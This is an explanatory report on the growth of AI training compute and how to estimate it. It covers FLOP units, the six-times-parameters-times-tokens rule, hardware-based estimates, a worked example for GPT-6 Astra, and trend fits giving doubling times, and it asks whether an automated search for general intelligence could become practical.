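# Growth in AI training compute and whether it makes an automated search for general intelligence practical

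## What training compute is and why its growth matters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers usually count only the training run that produces the finished model, not the trial runs before it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010 and attributes most of the growth to higher spending. Some researchers think such growth favours methods that learn or search more than it favours systems that people design by hand. In the boldest version of this idea, a computer search with enough compute could find general intelligence, much as biological evolution did.

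### How a neural network learns

Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of words, and passes them through layers of simple connected units. It then outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each word that might come next. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a slightly altered version of the total. Large models have many billions of weights.

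Training sets those weights. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to match. It repeats this an enormous number of times with further examples. A model can learn to recognise a face this way without anyone writing rules for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, the early layers of an image model come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

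Developers train large models in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Language models mostly learn to predict the next piece of a text. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. Developers may train it further on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards the better attempts. A computer can often check the answers to maths and coding tasks, while rewards for tasks that are a matter of taste are based on human judgements.

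Training compute includes pre-training and post-training, but not inference, which is running the finished model for a user. Keeping the three apart has become more important because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from pre-training bigger models with more data and computing power. A figure for pre-training alone may therefore miss a good part of the computation that went into a recent model.

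### FLOP, FLOP/s and the petaflop/s-day

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines it as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on floating-point numbers, which are a computer's version of decimals. Training runs involve so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10^23.

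FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, so it relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. Confusing the two is probably the most common mistake in reading about training compute. "FLOPS" usually means operations per second and "FLOPs" usually means a number of operations, but many writers use them loosely. "Compute" is also ambiguous, since people sometimes use the word for the speed of a processor or for the chips themselves.

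A machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s, or one petaflop/s, for a day of 86,400 seconds performs 8.64 x 10^19 FLOP. Older papers use this amount as a unit called the petaflop/s-day. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines it this way, and OpenAI also used it in a 2018 analysis of the growth in training compute. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces the footnote in which OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour and rounded it to 10^20 operations. The rounding overstates the unit by about 16 percent, which is small compared with the errors in most estimates.

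One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 x 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, at about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 x 10^17 FLOP.

Compute figures can also differ by a factor of two depending on how operations are counted. Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. OpenAI counted this as two operations, but some papers count it as one "multiply-add", so their totals need doubling before they can be compared with OpenAI's.

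OpenAI named better algorithms, data, and compute as the three drivers of AI progress. Compute is the easiest of them to measure. OpenAI also argued for counting the operations used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre, because that count was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

Kaplan and colleagues then expressed the link as a formula. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell smoothly as compute rose, in proportion to compute raised to the power -0.05, provided the model was the right size and had enough data. Under that rule, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Loss is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, but the regularity gave developers a reason to expect some improvement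 from a larger run before paying for it.

### Three ways to write a growth rate

The same growth may appear as a factor per year, as orders of magnitude per year, or as a doubling time. Two formulas connect them:

- orders of magnitude per year = log10(growth factor per year)
- doubling time in months = 12 x 0.301 / (orders of magnitude per year)

The 0.301 is log10(2), the fraction of an order of magnitude in one doubling.

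Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a growth rate of 5x a year for the training compute of leading language models since 2020. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so this is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The logarithm of 2 is 0.301, so training compute doubles every 12 x 0.301 / 0.699 months, or about every 5.2 months.

Doubling times are vivid but awkward to calculate with. Orders of magnitude are easier because they turn multiplication into addition. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 5x annual growth came from spending that grew 4x a year and chips that delivered 1.25x as many operations per dollar each year. In orders of magnitude, that is 0.6 plus 0.1, or 0.7 a year. The corresponding doubling times are 6 months and 37 months, which are hard to combine mentally into the overall doubling time of 5.2 months.

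Counting in orders of magnitude also makes it easy to estimate how long a gap will take to close. Going from 10^25 to 10^30 FLOP is an increase of five orders of magnitude, which takes about seven years at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, if the growth holds. Growth of 5x a year is growth of 400 percent, but percentages are best avoided here because readers often mistake a 200 percent increase for a doubling when it is a tripling.

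### What people mean by artificial general intelligence

The goal in the argument is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. It has never had one agreed meaning. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic usefulness, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

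Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also count ten faculties, including perception, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Instead of a single score, they prefer a profile that shows, for each faculty, what share of a representative sample of adults the system outperforms. An average would hide cases where a system is far above most people in one faculty and below them in another.

The choice of definition for general intelligence can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the median expert answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues think definitions explain some, but by no means all, of the disagreement among forecasters.

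In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, while the first large language models were general, in the sense that one could ask them almost anything, but not very good.

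In an argument based on evolution, general intelligence should mean roughly what it means in *AI-GAs*, a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Jeff Clune, which is AI as smart as humans or smarter, because human minds are what evolution is known to have produced. Brockman and Huang's verdict on GPT-6 Astra, right or wrong, concerns one finished model. It doesn't settle whether a search that began with something much simpler could reach the same level, or how much compute that would take.

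### Hand design and automated search

Clune calls the usual way of building AI the manual approach. Researchers invent parts, such as a new kind of layer, a form of memory or a rule for updating weights, and must then combine them all. Training sets the weights, but people design the architecture, the learning rule and the training tasks. In an automated search, an algorithm proposes many candidate designs, tests them and builds on those that do well. Clune would extend this search to everything people now design, using an algorithm that starts simple and eventually produces general intelligence.

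An automated search for general intelligence has two nested loops. The inner loop is ordinary training, in which one candidate learns from data or experience. The outer loop changes the learner itself, judging each candidate by how well its training went.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, gave an AI agent the 630 lines of code that train a small language model. In each round of the outer loop, the agent changed the code, trained the model for a short fixed time (the inner loop), and kept the change if it helped. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the same 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster.

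A search therefore takes roughly the compute of one inner loop times the number of candidates, plus whatever the outer loop uses to generate them. If each of Karpathy's experiments had used 10^17 FLOP (an invented figure), 700 of them would have used 7 x 10^19 FLOP. The multiplication matters little when the model is tiny, but if a candidate can be judged only after a training run of the largest size, a search over 700 candidates takes the compute of 700 such runs.

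Much therefore depends on how good the outer loop's guesses are. Kahn notes that older systems for automating machine learning tended to try random variations or use evolutionary algorithms, which alter and recombine the best designs so far. Karpathy's agent could read research papers and form hypotheses, and he dismissed an older technique, the automated search for network architectures, as "totally useless by comparison". An agent with some understanding of the problem should need fewer trials. But such an agent is also a product of earlier hand design and a very large training run, so a search that relies on it has not started from simple beginnings. Evolution, which is the outer loop in Clune's comparison, had no such help. The inner loop was an animal learning during its life.

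### The claim and the steps needed to check it

The argument runs as a chain:

1. The compute available for training grows exponentially.
2. An automated search can turn more compute into better designs.
3. Evolution shows that a search of this kind can succeed, because it started from simple replicators and produced the human mind.
4. So at some level of compute, an artificial search for general intelligence becomes practical.

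Each step in the argument can fail separately. Exponential growth may slow before it reaches the level required. OpenAI expected the trend to last for some years but said that cost and physics would eventually limit it. A search can also use any amount of compute and still find only poor designs. Evolution is strong evidence that such a search can work, but it is a weak guide to how much compute one would need. Clune grants that evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation" and treats it as an open question how to capture what made it work with an amount of computation that computers can supply. Ajeya Cotra, who has studied how much compute advanced AI might take, estimated the computation done by all nervous systems over evolution at about 10^41 FLOP. The last step depends mostly on whether the search is practical, since one that is possible in principle may still be centuries out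 of reach.

Checking the chain mostly means estimating its quantities. The supply of compute can be projected by estimating the FLOP used in many training runs, fitting a trend, and extending it as far as money, chips and electricity will allow. Past progress in AI can show how much compute has contributed to general-purpose learning, compared with better ideas and more data, and therefore how plausible the second link is. The compute needed for the search is harder to estimate. It requires a description of what the search would have to do, an estimate of its compute based on evolution, and a review of how much compute past searches used and what they found. Dividing the gap between need and supply by the yearly growth in supply, with both measured in orders of magnitude, gives a first estimate of the years remaining.

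## Estimating the compute of a single training run

Developers of leading AI models seldom publish how much compute a training run took, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method, operation counting, starts from the model and works out how much arithmetic it needed to learn from its training data. The other, the hardware method, starts from the chips and works out how much arithmetic they did during the run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) credits both methods to OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute. Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, *Estimation*, recommends operation counting when there is enough information for it, because the hardware method usually involves guessing how hard the chips worked.

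### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, performs two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition.

In training, a backward pass follows, in which the training program works out how to change the weights. It takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because the program has two things to calculate at every layer. One is how the error would change with each of the layer's weights. The other is how the error would change with each of the layer's inputs, which the program needs in order to carry on back to the layer before. So the backward pass takes four operations per weight and the two passes together take six, a breakdown that *ScAn-Bench* (2026) also uses. Researchers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters,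 nearly all of which are weights, and so the rule is:

training compute = 6 x parameters x training tokens

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, makes a good historical example because OpenAI published both numbers. It has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 x 1.75 x 10^11 x 3 x 10^11 = 3.15 x 10^23 FLOP

That is about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, or some 600,000 times the compute of AlexNet eight years earlier.

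Training compute depends as much on the number of tokens as on the number of parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to a dozen small models. Three of them have 8 billion parameters, but their training compute ranges from 4.8 x 10^22 to 1.7 x 10^24 FLOP, a 36-fold difference, because one was trained on 1 trillion tokens and another on 36 trillion.

Repeated data counts every time the model goes through it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models fall under the EU's AI Act, which sets some of its thresholds in FLOP. In one worked example, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as 10 trillion tokens. Using the size of the dataset instead would make the estimate 164 times too low.

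The rule needs a correction for sparse models. In the most common kind, the mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate groups of weights called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should include only the active parameters, those used for any one token. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical future model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active. Using the total would overstate its training compute 18-fold.

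A smaller error is that the rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. This work grows with the context, the length of text the model handles at once. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) accounts for it by adding 12 x layers x width x context length for each token, where the width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so this adds only about 3 percent. With a context of 100,000 tokens, it would more than double the total.

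The other error affects small models. Every language model has a table of embeddings, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The model looks these numbers up instead of multiplying by them, which takes almost no compute. Epoch AI added up the operations, layer by layer, in the original transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models now follow, and got about 7 x 10^18 FLOP. The short rule gives 9.6 x 10^18, mostly because it includes the embeddings. In a very large model, the embeddings are too small a share of the parameters to matter.

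### Counting the chips

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = number of chips x peak speed x utilisation x time

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum rate, in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the run achieves. Runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50 percent.

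Sometimes a developer reports chips and time as a single number. OpenAI wrote that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day or 250 of them for ten. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 x 10^14 FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With 30 percent utilisation, Epoch AI's estimate is:

2,500 x 1.25 x 10^14 x 0.3 x 86,400 = 8.1 x 10^21 FLOP

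Both methods are worth using when there is enough information for each. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared them on 23 estimates and found an average difference of about 1.4x. It recommends taking the geometric mean of the two results, which is the square root of their product.

A much larger gap usually means that one of the inputs is wrong. A quick test is to divide the operation count by chips × peak speed × time, which gives the run's implied utilisation. A result above 100 percent is impossible, and probably means that the operation count was based on a sparse model's total parameters instead of its active ones. A result of 4 percent suggests that the operation count leaves out some of the work or that chips sat idle.

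One of the European Commission's own examples does badly on this test. An unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters used 370,000 H100 chip-hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 x 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50 percent utilisation. By operation counting, the model would have needed about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. More likely, the chips ran far below 50 percent utilisation, or they spent much of the time on something else, such as running a larger model for the small one to imitate.

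### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It has not disclosed the number of parameters, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, so nobody outside OpenAI can count the operations. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips on which most developers train their models). Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company used them for pre-training at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Jensen Huang, whose company made the chips, said they were Grace Blackwell chips.

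The rest has to come from assumptions. Suppose that OpenAI used exactly 100,000 chips, that each has a peak speed of 2.5 x 10^15 FLOP/s, that utilisation was 35 percent and that the run lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

100,000 x 2.5 x 10^15 x 0.35 x 7.8 x 10^6 = 6.8 x 10^26 FLOP

The calculation gives about 7 x 10^26 FLOP, more than 2,000 times the figure for GPT-3. Epoch AI's estimate is about 1.4 times as high, at about 9.4 x 10^26, and is the highest for any model in its database, as Our World in Data reported in December 2026. A run of 124 days, the use of 138,000 chips or a utilisation of 48 percent would each close the gap, and all three are plausible.

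| Changed assumption | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 x 10^26 |
| 150,000 chips | 1.0 x 10^27 |
| 30% utilisation | 5.8 x 10^26 |
| 50% utilisation | 9.7 x 10^26 |
| 60 days | 4.5 x 10^26 |
| 120 days | 9.1 x 10^26 |
| Peak speed of 5 x 10^15 FLOP/s | 1.4 x 10^27 |

The formula is a product, so errors in its inputs multiply. With 60 days and 30 percent utilisation, the result falls to 3.9 x 10^26. With 150,000 chips, 120 days and 50 percent utilisation, it rises to 1.9 x 10^27, five times the lower figure. It makes little sense to give an estimate like this to more than one significant figure.

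The higher peak speed in the table comes from using lower-precision numbers. Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and a chip works faster when the numbers are shorter. A Grace Blackwell GPU reaches about 2.5 x 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's article on decentralised training uses about 5.4 x 10^15 FLOP/s for each GPU of this type, so applying that figure to a 16-bit run would roughly double the compute estimate. Makers' data sheets can cause a similar error, since they often print a speed twice as high that applies only when half of the weights are zero. If two estimates of the same run differ by almost exactly a factor of two, the peak speed is the first thing to check.

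Neither Epoch AI nor the European Commission adjusts for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, although it is less precise. Some of the recorded growth in training compute therefore reflects a move to numbers with fewer bits.

News reports can also mix up the units of hardware. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) has the right unit in its headline, but its text refers to more than 100,000 "server racks". Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would mean 7.2 million GPUs and a run of about 5 x 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that 3.7 million such GPUs would need about ten gigawatts of power, so this run would have needed nearly twenty gigawatts, several times the output of the largest nuclear power stations.

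### When the details are missing

If a developer reveals neither the model's size nor its chips, but the cost of the run is public, one can divide that cost by the price of a chip-hour to get the number of chip-hours, then use the hardware method. Suppose a run cost $20 million and an H100 rents for $2 an hour. That pays for 10 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s and 40 percent utilisation, they deliver about 1.4 x 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the compute of Mistral Large, a French language model, from its training cost and a cloud company's prices.

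Statements about cost tend to be vague. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI could conclude only that the run took between 1.1 x 10^25 and 1.0 x 10^26 FLOP. They also often leave unclear whether the cost covers only the chips for the final run or also salaries and earlier experiments.

Benchmark scores are the last resort for estimating training compute. Epoch AI takes models whose compute it knows, plots their scores on a test against their compute, and fits an S-shaped curve. It uses the curve to estimate an unknown model's compute from its score, repeats this for other tests, and takes the median. To test this method, Epoch AI hid the compute of known models one at a time and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 x 10^24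 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 x 10^24.

The method assumes that a model whose training compute is unknown scores about as well as the known models would with the same compute. A newer model with better algorithms will score higher for the same compute, so the method will overestimate its compute. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation when they answer. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

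Because estimates vary so much in quality, Epoch AI sorts them into three confidence classes. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes them. Each class stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. For an estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the ranges are:

| Class | Margin | Range (FLOP) | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | 3 x 10^25 to 3 x 10^26 | A technical paper that gives chips and training time |
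| Likely | 10x either way | 10^25 to 10^27 | A detailed leak, or the size of a data centre |
| Speculative | 31x either way | 3 x 10^24 to 3 x 10^27 | The compute of other models with similar abilities |

An estimate can still be classed as Confident if only the utilisation is a guess, since utilisation usually falls in the narrow range of 30 to 50 percent. Epoch AI's example of a Likely estimate is MedBERT, a medical language model. Epoch AI knew the chip and the training time but not the number precision, which could change the answer by a factor of four. Its example of a Speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time.

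The Speculative range extends a factor of 31 in either direction, so it is nearly a thousandfold from end to end. A factor of 31 is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about two years of growth at 5x a year. Cotra's estimate for evolution is about 14 orders of magnitude above GPT-6 Astra's run, so an error of this size in a single estimate would hardly change the comparison.

### What counts as part of a run

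Two people with complete records of the same project could still report very different compute totals if they disagree about what counts as part of the run.

Many models start from the weights of an older one. Epoch AI and the European Commission both include the base model's training compute in the total. Leaving it out would make a lightly adapted model seem to have gained its abilities with almost no compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 x 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of its pre-training compute. Counting only the fine-tuning would therefore give a total about a hundred times too low. Adding up the compute of many models can produce the opposite error, because the same base model may be counted several times.

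Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) breaks down the compute for a common method. Generating the answers takes 2 operations per parameter for each token. An older copy of the model, which helps keep the new version from changing too much, then processes the answers for another 2. Updating the weights takes the usual 6, for a total of 10, so the ordinary rule would miss 40 percent of the work. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters learned from 20 trillion tokens in pre-training and then generated 800 billion tokens in reinforcement learning. Pre-training would take 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning 8 x 10^23, or about 7 percent as much.

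Leaving out post-training used to make compute estimates only slightly too low. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models got about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training until new reasoning methods arrived around September 2024. Developers have since expanded post-training quickly. The estimate of 7 x 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra may therefore be too low, because it is based on the 100,000 GPUs used for pre-training and does not separately count reinforcement learning.

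In some systems, nearly all of the compute goes into generating experience. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 5.4 x 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the computation. An automated search that tests its candidates in simulated worlds could easily have the same imbalance.

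Synthetic data, which is training data that another model generated, raises a similar question. By the usual rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion synthetic tokens takes 4.8 x 10^22 FLOP. But if a model with 400 billion parameters generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth, generating them took 8 x 10^24 FLOP, more than 160 times as much as the training.

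The European Commission would count the compute used to generate all 10 trillion tokens, including the discarded ones, unless the data is publicly available. It would not count the compute used to train the larger model. Erben and colleagues would count the compute for data that depends on the current state of the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's games did, but not for a dataset that other developers could reuse. Both rules are defensible, but they give very different totals for this small model. If a model does far better on tests than its reported compute would suggest, the difference may well come from compute that is counted in another developer's total.

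The widest gap is between the compute used for the final run and the compute used for the whole project. Published figures usually cover only the final run. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5's total development probably used more. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for pre-training GPT-4.5. Converting the full $5 billion, which also covered other models, into FLOP and treating it as a single training run would overestimate that run's compute by a factor of about 25.

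The European Commission's count of training compute leaves out trial runs that improve a model only through the lessons people learn from them. That is reasonable when people design the model by hand, but an automated search consists of trial runs. Counting only the final run would treat Karpathy's 700 experiments as a single short training run.

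## Fitting the trend and reporting a doubling time

To get a growth rate, an analyst plots the compute of many training runs against their dates and fits a line. Published doubling times for periods since 2012 range from about three months to more than two years. Analysts who include different models or cover different periods get different lines, even when they agree on the figures for every run.

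### A worked fit

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which models count.
2. Choose the period.
3. Take the base-10 logarithm of each model's compute and fit a straight line to it against the publication date.
4. Report the slope with its uncertainty, and convert it to a doubling time if readers will want one.

If compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so a straight line fits the logarithm. The line's slope is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. Without logarithms, the largest one or two runs would determine the fit, since GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.

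The table below shows the procedure applied to seven models, each of which used more compute than any earlier model in the database. Epoch AI supplies the first six estimates and Our World in Data reports the seventh. To keep the example short, the table omits a few models that briefly held the record in between.

| Model | Published | Years after GPT-3 (t) | FLOP | Logarithm (y) | Actual ÷ fitted |
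|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0 | 3.1 x 10^23 | 23.49 | 0.9 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 1.85 | 2.5 x 10^24 | 24.40 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.80 | 2.1 x 10^25 | 25.32 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 3.53 | 5.0 x 10^25 | 25.70 | 1.2 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.73 | 3.5 x 10^26 | 26.54 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.12 | 5.0 x 10^26 | 26.70 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6.30 | 9.4 x 10^26 | 26.97 | 0.5 |

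The least-squares formula for the slope is:

slope = sum of (t - mean t)(y - mean y) / sum of (t - mean t)^2 = 16.34 / 27.41 = 0.596

The record grew by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.9x, which means it doubled every 6.1 months. The scatter of the points around the line gives a 90 percent interval of roughly 3.3x to 4.8x a year. The last column compares each model with the line, and GPT-6 Astra is at half the value the line predicts.

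A common shortcut is to skip the fit and draw a line from the first point to the last, which here gives 3.6x a year. This ignores five of the seven models, so the result depends entirely on the other two. The fit has a milder form of the same weakness, because points far from the middle of the period affect the slope most. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra had used twice as much compute, the slope would hardly change, but doubling GPT-6 Astra's compute would raise growth from 3.9x to 4.2x a year. Dropping GPT-6 Astra from the fit raises growth to 4.5x.

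With more models, analysts often get the interval from a bootstrap. They draw a random sample from their data, allowing repeats, refit the line, and do this many times. Sevilla and colleagues drew 1,000 such samples. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between a half and two, so that the interval would reflect errors in the estimates as well as chance in which models were in the dataset.

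It is safer to compute the interval for the slope and then convert it to a doubling time. Faster growth means a shorter doubling time, so the ends of the interval swap places, and a slope near zero gives a doubling time near infinity. For game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues found a slope between 0.0 and 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. Their interval for the doubling time runs from -4.1 to 35.5 months, which makes no sense as a range and shows only that 13 systems were too few and too varied to reveal a trend.

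### OpenAI's 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, covered 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. It found that training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, with a doubling time of 3.4 months, which OpenAI originally reported as 3.5.

The doubling time is easy to check by hand. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, a span of 61 months. Eighteen doublings make 262,144, so a 300,000-fold increase takes about 18.2. Dividing 61 months by 18.2 gives a doubling time of 3.4 months. At that pace compute grows about 11.5x a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10.

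The doubling time depends on the end date, though. OpenAI compared its 300,000-fold rise with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and wrote that a two-year doubling time would have given only a 7x increase. A 7x increase at that pace takes 67 months, which is the time from AlexNet to the article's publication in May 2018, seven months after AlphaGo Zero. Spreading the 300,000-fold rise over 67 months would make the doubling time 3.7 months.

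OpenAI chose systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. It did not apply these criteria strictly, since the chart includes DQN, an Atari-playing program from 2013 that used about 1/200 of the compute AlexNet had used a year earlier. Another of the 15 points, Google's neural architecture search, is itself an automated search. OpenAI counted all 12,800 networks that the search trained, for a total of 22 petaflop/s-days. Each network averaged about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of AlexNet's total.

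Much of the 300,000-fold rise depends on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's figures imply that it used about 1.5 x 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at 6.5 x 10^20, about 230 times less. The gap is about as large as one would expect if Epoch AI's figure covers the learning but leaves out the games the program played against itself, which took nearly all of the computation.

With the lower figure, the largest run of 2012 to 2017 in Epoch AI's list is GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, at about 14,000 times AlexNet's compute. A line from AlexNet to GNMT gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to OpenAI's. But no model in the list used more compute than GNMT until May 2018, and that one used only a third more. A line from AlexNet to the May 2018 model gives 4.7 months. Ending the line just after a big jump almost always makes growth look faster than it was.

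OpenAI thought the trend could last for several more years, but it soon stopped. In a 2021 analysis that Sevilla and colleagues discuss, Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced a more than 500-fold increase over that period. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020.

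### Why a larger dataset gave 5.7 months

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 models from 1952 to 2022. Each model had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. Models from 2020 onward had not had time to gather citations, so they chose these partly by judgement. They removed five models that used unusually little compute for their time, mostly from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek.

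Sevilla and colleagues found a clear change around 2010. Before then, compute doubled every 17 to 29 months, roughly matching Moore's law; afterwards, it doubled every 4 to 9 months. Starting the modern period in 2012, with AlexNet, made almost no difference, as the central estimate was 5.6 months for 2010 to 2022 and 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. OpenAI had found a similar rate for the earlier period in a 2019 addendum to its own article, and noted that booms and busts in AI funding had little effect on the trend.

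So why did OpenAI get 3.4? To find out, Sevilla and colleagues split their own data at December 2017, where OpenAI's ended.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale models | Large-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months (from September 2015) |

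For OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 models, nearly the same as OpenAI's. Most of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates therefore comes from the years that followed.

In the column for all models, compute doubled every 3.7 months in the earlier period and every 4.5 months in the later one, but only every 5.7 months over the whole decade. The line fitted to the earlier period ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line fitted to the later period starts at about 5 x 10^19, a 20-fold drop. Several huge game-playing runs near the end of 2017 had pulled up the end of the earlier line. A line fitted to the whole decade averages over this drop, so it rises more slowly than either of the shorter lines.

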